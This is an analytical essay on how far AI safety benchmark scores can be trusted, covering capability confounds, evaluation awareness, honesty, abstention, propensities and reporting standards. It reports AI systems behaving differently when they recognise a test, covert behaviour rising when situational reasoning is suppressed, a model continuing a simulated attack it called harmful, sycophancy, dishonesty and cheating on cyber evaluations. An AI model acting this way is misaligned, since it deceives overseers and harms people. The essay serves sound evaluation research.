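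Freiesleben responds that a real causal structure would produce systematic correlations, so agreement with the network is at least a necessary condition. But an ability that all models have to the same degree can cause their success without producing any correlation in their scores. Agreement with the network is therefore neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for a causal claim. He adds that even without a common cause, agreement partly justifies describing models in psychological terms. This is reasonable for predicting the scores of models trained in the usual way, but it is not enough for predicting what will happen when developers change their methods.

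The causal account is also more practical for models than Freiesleben suggests. Experimenters can remove a small part of a model's weights and then restore it, which they cannot do with a person's memory. Kumaran and colleagues changed how often a model declined to answer by altering its internal activity. So far such experiments support claims about particular behaviours, and Freiesleben is right that nobody has done the same for reasoning as a whole. Evaluators can use a network to specify what they mean by reasoning and what results they expect. If they also claim that reasoning is a distinct ability that produces the scores, they need interventions to support that claim.

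### Constructs that are sums of their parts

Some useful categories don't require a common cause. Psychologists call a construct formative if its parts define it, as income, education and occupation define socioeconomic status. Someone who loses a job has a lower status, but their education stays the same. A formative construct C is a weighted sum of measures:

C = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃

In factor analysis, a latent factor produces the scores, so tests of the same factor should correlate. A formative construct is instead made up of its parts, which need not correlate. The five signs in the Apgar score for newborns are an example.

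DeepMind's metacognition score could be formative in this sense. DeepMind could define metacognition as the sum of metacognitive knowledge, monitoring and control, and weak correlations among the three would then be no objection. But DeepMind would have to justify the weight given to each part, and leaving out a part would change what the score means. Nor could good metacognition explain why a model monitors well, since monitoring is part of the score.

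Freiesleben defines a reasoning score in a similar way, as a weighted average of tasks such as continuing sequences and solving syllogisms. He then tests whether the average correlates as expected with other capabilities. An average can pass this test even if its parts have nothing in common. Suppose that three reasoning tasks are uncorrelated with each other but each correlates .40 with working memory. Their average correlates with working memory at:

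(3 × .40) / √3 ≈ .69

An evaluator who expected reasoning and working memory to be related would see a strong correlation and might conclude that the benchmark measures one ability. The evaluator could find out that it combines three unrelated abilities only by checking the correlations among the three tasks.

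## How should safety-relevant evaluations be read in light of this?

A score that combines unrelated abilities matters most when someone uses it to judge whether a model is safe. Suppose a model scores 70 percent on a test of situational awareness, which means knowing what it is and what circumstances it is in, including whether someone is testing it. A reader concludes that the model could behave well during tests and badly afterwards. That conclusion depends on five claims:

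1. The model would get a similar score with different questions and different wording.
2. Models that do well on this test also do well on other tests of situational awareness.
3. The score adds something to what general capability already tells us.
4. The model would use the ability outside the test.
5. The ability would make harm more likely, given the safeguards around the model.

The first three claims concern reliability, convergent validity and discriminant validity. The fourth requires evidence from realistic conditions, and the fifth requires an account of how the harm would happen.

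Other labels can fail at different points. A high score on planning puzzles supports a warning about long cyberattacks only if both require the same kind of planning. A high self-monitoring score may be less reassuring than readers usually assume when they reason that a model that notices its mistakes could stop. The score may rise only because the model answers more questions correctly, which undermines the third claim. A model may also notice a mistake and carry on, which undermines the fourth.

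### Safety scores that follow capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested the third claim for many safety benchmarks at once. They gave 26 chat models 12 capability benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, and used the first principal component as a measure of general capability. It captured 70.8 percent of the variation. They then calculated its rank correlation with each safety benchmark, scored so that higher always meant safer:

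| Benchmark | Intended subject | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of moral norms | .82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | .81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | .79 |
| BBQ, longer items | Social bias | .77 |
| BBQ, short items | Social bias | −.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text adventure games | −.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not telling users what they want to hear | −.67 |

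A typical capability benchmark would correlate at about .84 with this component (the square root of .708). ETHICS and TruthfulQA therefore ranked the models almost as another capability benchmark would. BBQ's two kinds of item gave opposite results. A combined accuracy score, like the one Desai and colleagues found to track reasoning, hides this difference. The figure for the short items is uncertain because its 95 percent interval, based on 26 models, just includes zero.

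Ren and colleagues suggest that scores on tests of moral knowledge rise with capability while scores on tests of moral behaviour do not, but they warn against assuming this without measuring it. They treat negative correlations as a sign that a benchmark is hard to misuse, because a developer cannot improve the score just by building a more capable model. They are right, but the correlation of −.67 for sycophancy still shows a close relationship with capability, since the more capable models were more sycophantic.

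The choice of metric can also decide the result. Across chat models, one measure of calibration error correlated at .20 with accuracy on MMLU, while the Brier score, another common measure of calibration, correlated at .955. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome. If one model is right 60 percent of the time and always states 60 percent confidence, and another is right 90 percent of the time and always states 90 percent, both are perfectly calibrated. But their Brier scores are .60 × .40 = .24 and .90 × .10 = .09. Lower is better, so the second model appears better calibrated only because it is more accurate.

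"Safetywashing" is the paper's name for presenting capability gains as safety progress. A safety benchmark's correlation with capability gives a rough check for it. If a new model is one standard deviation more capable than its predecessor, and the benchmark correlates at .82 with capability, we would expect its safety score to rise by about .82 standard deviations from the capability gain alone. A rise of that size is therefore no evidence that the developer's safety research worked. It may still benefit users, since a model that makes fewer mistakes will cause fewer accidents. On the sycophancy test, we would expect the score to fall by .67 standard deviations, so an unchanged score would count as progress.

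The models in this study date from 2024 or earlier, and the correlations may have changed since. Ren and colleagues recommend reporting every new safety benchmark's correlation with capability.

### Situational awareness and evaluation awareness

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could make AI systems hard to control, such as strategic deception and autonomous replication. Three reviewers rated each study on whether it measured the intended property, whether it covered all of that property, and whether its results would apply outside the experiment. No study received the top rating on the last criterion.

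Six of the studies concerned situational awareness, and they were evenly split. Uuk and colleagues judged the property "weakly implausible", partly because the positive studies could not distinguish self-knowledge from memory. A model that recognises a public benchmark may have seen it in training. The verdict would have been "highly implausible" under stricter ratings and could have been "weakly plausible" under more generous ones. It also describes the quality and direction of evidence from models released up to mid-2025, so it is a poor basis for saying that current models lack situational awareness.

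Scores on the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), a large set of questions about a model's own nature and circumstances, correlate moderately with MMLU scores. A real ability would probably correlate with general capability, so this is a weaker reason than it seems to doubt that SAD measures situational awareness specifically, as Uuk and colleagues do. It would be more informative to know whether SAD correlates more strongly with other tests of situational awareness than with MMLU.

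*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) makes this kind of comparison for evaluation awareness, the narrower ability to distinguish a test from real use. It uses six measures on up to 37 open models from seven families. Only one of the 15 correlations between the measures was statistically significant.

Only some of those correlations bear on whether evaluation awareness is one ability, because some of the six measures concern how a model responds to a cue, and a model could recognise a test without changing its behaviour. The most relevant pair of measures both test recognition. In the first, models sorted conversation transcripts into tests and real use. The best model had an AUROC of .714, compared with .819 for people. The second separated format from purpose, so that some real requests looked like benchmark questions and some test prompts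 looked like casual chat. The best score fell to .622. Gemma 2 9B dropped from .676 to .508, about chance, because it had mostly been recognising the format of benchmarks.

The two tests correlated at −.18 across 32 models, with a 95 percent interval from about −.50 to .18. This rules out strong agreement if the models are independent, but they come from only seven families, so they may not be independent. Many models also scored near chance, so noise may hide some agreement.

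Low scores can also understate what a model represents internally. When Nayan and colleagues reworded the SAD questions, Gemma's accuracy fell from 57.5 to 33.8 percent, but a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity could still distinguish the two kinds of question almost perfectly. The wrong answers therefore do not show that the model lacks this information, although it may not use it.

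Evaluation awareness can change the results of other safety tests. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which suppressing a model's reasoning about its situation increased covert behaviour. The model therefore looked safer in ordinary tests than it was without that reasoning.

The effect does not always go in that direction. Nayan and colleagues added different sentences to harmful requests and measured how often 35 models complied. Telling models that a grader would assess the response reduced compliance by 4.8 percentage points on average, but telling them that the situation was real reduced it by 5.8 points. In Llama 3.1 8B, strengthening an internal signal for "evaluation" made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests. An evaluator who finds that a model recognises tests still has to measure how recognition changes its behaviour.

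### Honesty and abstention

Accuracy and honesty are easier to tell apart. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) compares what a model says under pressure with what it says when asked neutrally, so a model can be honest and wrong. Across 27 models, training compute correlated at .873 with accuracy and −.599 with honesty. These two figures limit how accuracy and honesty can relate to each other:

(.873 × −.599) ± √((1 − .873²)(1 − .599²)) = −.52 ± .39

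The correlation between accuracy and honesty must therefore lie between −.91 and −.13. In this sample, more accurate models tended to be less honest, so an evaluator could not use accuracy scores as a substitute for measuring honesty.

*From Values to Benchmarks* (2026), which tests models for use by the Dutch government, also scores factuality and honesty separately. GPT-5 had the highest score for factuality (.76) and the lowest for honesty (.14), while the older GPT-4o scored .43 for honesty. But across all the models tested, the two scores had a weak positive relationship, whereas the relationship in MASK was negative. The two benchmarks were run on different sets of models, and they may also measure different things as "honesty". Running both on the same models would help show why the results differ.

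Evaluators often take abstention as a sign that a model can detect the limits of its knowledge. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that more accurate models were not better at abstaining, and that larger Llama models were no better than smaller ones. Its main measure is recall, the share of questions a model declines out of those it should decline. A model that declined everything would have perfect recall. Excessive declining is unlikely to explain these results, because the models rarely declined questions they should have answered, but anyone who uses recall alone on a new model should check how often it does so.

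Models can decline to answer for different reasons. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) separates whether the model's answer would be correct from whether the question has an answer. For example, a model might recognise that nobody can know next year's lottery numbers, yet fail to notice that it is about to get a chemistry question wrong. The prompt can also cause abstention that has little to do with knowledge. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) found that adding an "Unknown" option led models to abstain on problems they could solve. A high abstention rate on a multiple-choice test may therefore reflect the options offered.

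### Two calculations for reading a profile

Safety reports often cite several tests that point the same way. If the tests correlate strongly, they provide less separate evidence than their number suggests. For n tests with an average correlation of r, the equivalent number of independent tests is:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Epoch AI's benchmarks within a single category typically correlate at about .8. Five tests that correlate at .8 count as 5 / (1 + 4 × .8) = 5 / 4.2, or about 1.2 independent tests. Adding tests hardly helps, because even an unlimited number would count as only 1 / .8 = 1.25.

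The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each test has a variance of 1, the average of five independent tests has a variance of .20. If every pair of tests correlates at .8, the variance is .84, about the same as for the average of 1.2 independent tests.

Strong correlations between tests are useful for measuring what the tests share. The average of these five tests would measure that with a reliability of about .95. But a model that passes all five gives its developer far fewer than five separate reasons to call it safe. If the tests share a flaw, such as a format that makes models more cautious, all five results may be wrong in the same way.

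Strong correlations also make the gaps in a capability profile less reliable. For two tests with the same spread and the same reliability, the reliability of the difference between their scores is:

(reliability − correlation) / (1 − correlation)

If two tests each have a reliability of .9 and correlate at .8, the reliability of the difference between their scores is (.9 − .8) / (1 − .8) = .5. Half of the variation in that difference is noise, even though each test is quite reliable. Executive tasks scored by subtracting one condition from another lose reliability for the same reason.

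Suppose that scores on each test have a standard deviation of 10 points across models. The measurement error in the gap then has a standard deviation of 10 × √(.1 + .1), or about 4.5 points, so noise could easily produce a gap of up to 8.8 points. The gaps have a standard deviation of only 6.3 points across models, so about five models in six would have a gap too small to distinguish from noise.

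A profile of ten faculties has 45 gaps between pairs. If a model had no real strengths or weaknesses, about two of these gaps would exceed 8.8 points by chance. A reader who looks for the largest gap will probably find one of them.

More reliable tests help a great deal. If both tests have a reliability of .98, the reliability of the difference between their scores rises to .90. CogBattery's working-memory tasks came close to that, but in a sample of very different models. Even a reliable gap between scores may only reflect the tests' different formats.

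### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A capability is what a system can do, and a propensity is what it tends to do. A model that can write a convincing lie may rarely lie, and one that can recognise a dangerous action may take it anyway. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, an October 2026 report from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues found that Anthropic's Mythos 5 often continued a simulated attack on a software maintainer even when it said, in answer to a separate question, that the attack would harm a real person.

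DeepMind's taxonomy of ten faculties covers only capabilities. It leaves out propensities, which Burnell and colleagues call critical for decisions about deployment and governance. A complete cognitive profile would therefore still omit much of the information a safety decision requires.

Propensities also need a different kind of measurement. More capability never makes success less likely in standard item response theory, but a model can have too much or too little of a propensity. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a choice between $10 for certain, a 50 percent chance of $30 and a 1 percent chance of $500. The expected values are $10, $15 and $5, so the second option is best, but a very cautious model takes the $10 and a reckless one tries for the $500.

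Their statistical model gives each item a lower limit l and an upper limit u:

P(success) = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

Here θ is the model's propensity, σ is the S-shaped curve from item response theory, a sets its steepness, and A scales the highest probability to 1. For the money question, θ is risk aversion and the limits are −3 and 1. With a = 1.65, a model at −1 always succeeds, a model at either limit succeeds about 54 percent of the time, and a model at −5 or 3 succeeds about 4 percent of the time. Models at −5 and 3 would get the same score for opposite reasons, so an evaluator could not tell from success rates alone which was reckless.

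Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used system prompts to push models from six families toward different levels of four propensities, including risk aversion and a tendency to answer questions beyond their knowledge. A propensity estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on other tasks, and propensities and capabilities together predicted behaviour better than either alone. This is encouraging evidence that researchers can measure propensities, but the study tested prompted tendencies, and those that arise in training may be less consistent across situations.

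*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) provides more scales of this kind and notes that the European Union's code of practice for AI also asks developers to consider propensities.

A single genuine success proves that a model has a capability, but measuring a propensity takes many trials in realistic conditions because a propensity is a rate. If a model behaves well in all of 300 independent trials, its true rate of bad behaviour could still be as high as 1 percent. That rate would produce 10,000 incidents over a million similar uses.

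### Arguments from a missing ability

A developer may argue that a model is safe because it lacks an ability that some harm requires. For instance, a model that cannot tell tests from real use could not choose to behave well only during tests. This argument holds if its premises are true, but a low score on a test of a named ability is weak evidence for them.

A low score may reflect the test rather than the model's ability. Models can fail because they refuse, misunderstand the instructions or run out of time. AISI found in 2026 that raising agents' compute limit changed their measured capability. A model may also work around a missing ability, for example by keeping notes in a file, so a low memory score does not rule out its carrying out plans that last for weeks. To argue convincingly that a model cannot do something, evaluators would have to show that it also fails with the tools and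 compute a user could give it.

Separability matters here because the argument usually concerns a model that is strong in other ways. If situational awareness rises with general capability, a low score from a highly capable model is surprising, and an evaluator should first suspect the test. If the two vary independently, the low score is more believable. An evaluator also needs to know which is true to judge how long the argument will hold, since further general training might supply the missing ability.

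Thresholds tied to a named faculty have similar problems. Suppose a company promises extra safeguards for any model with an AUROC above .60 for evaluation awareness. Gemma 2 9B would need the safeguards under the transcript test (.676) but not under the test that separates format from purpose (.508). The company could change its obligations by changing the test, without altering the model or the promise.

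Measurement error adds to the problem. On a test with a reliability of .9 and a standard deviation of 10 points, a model that scores 66 could plausibly have a true score from about 60 to 72. If the threshold is 70, the company should not treat that score as a clear pass. It could set a lower threshold for further testing, or require safeguards unless the whole interval lies below 70.

### Testing the dangerous task directly

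Many safety decisions do not require a theory of cognitive faculties. If a model can break into a realistic computer network, a company has reason to restrict it, whether the model succeeded through planning, memory or some mixture that psychology has not named. AISI runs such tests, and in 2026 it reported that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its multi-step cyberattack simulations from start to finish. AISI's 2024 template for arguing that a model is safe because it lacks a capability also concerns a concrete capability, offensive cyber operations, rather than a general faculty.

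This is a strong argument, and it fits Messick and Kane's view that validity depends on how a score is used. Even Burnell and colleagues write that cognitive benchmarks do not replace testing a complete system on the work it will do. For a decision about one dangerous task, a good simulation of that task is usually more informative than a profile of ten faculties.

Such tests still need evidence of validity. AISI found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, so an evaluator has to check how a model succeeded. Failures are harder to interpret, since the model might have succeeded with another prompt or a larger budget. The choice of tasks matters too. Uuk and colleagues examined two studies that reached opposite conclusions about autonomous replication, in which an AI system copies itself to other computers and keeps itself running. Neither study tested the whole process under realistic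 obstacles.

Direct tests are least informative about dangers that nobody has simulated. Predicting whether a model that completes one cyberattack could also run a long fraud requires some idea of what the two tasks have in common. A shared faculty such as planning could be the basis for that prediction if planning scores predicted performance on new tasks better than general capability does. Evaluators who are not predicting performance on untested tasks can use a direct test without settling what planning is.

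### What an evaluation report should disclose

Readers can judge most of these inferences only if evaluators publish more than a score and a label. *CompanionBench* (2026), for example, scores 28 AI systems on ten aspects of emotional companionship and reports how strongly each aspect correlates with the average of the other nine. For two of them, emotional validation and a kind of emotional responsiveness, the correlation is at least .997. This simple disclosure lets readers see that those two scores add almost nothing to the overall score. However, the same language model graded every aspect, which may have raised the correlations.

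A report on a safety-relevant evaluation should include the following:

- **The intended conclusion.** The report should state which decision the score is meant to inform, whether it concerns a capability or a propensity, and how the ability or tendency could lead to harm.
- **The source of the test items.** *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that 27 percent of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed relied partly on convenience sampling, which means using whatever items were easy to obtain. The report should explain which situations the items represent and whether they could have been in the training data.
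- **The testing conditions.** These include the prompts, tools and compute limits, the number of refusals and unusable answers, and how far the score changed with different wording or a different grader.
- **Uncertainty.** The report should give the test's reliability among models similar to the one under evaluation, with an interval for each score and for any gap between scores that it discusses.
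- **Correlations with other tests.** Readers need to know how the score relates to other tests of the same ability, tests of different abilities and general capability, and how many models and families those figures come from. A developer testing a single model can cite figures from the benchmark's creators.
- **Signs that the model recognised the test.** Nayan and colleagues recommend pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they resemble a test, along with harmless prompts that show how much results vary for other reasons. In their own study, that background variation averaged only .14 percentage points. The report should say whether recognition made the model's behaviour better or worse.
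- **The result that would have changed the conclusion.** Evaluators should write this down before testing, so that readers can tell whether the model could have failed.
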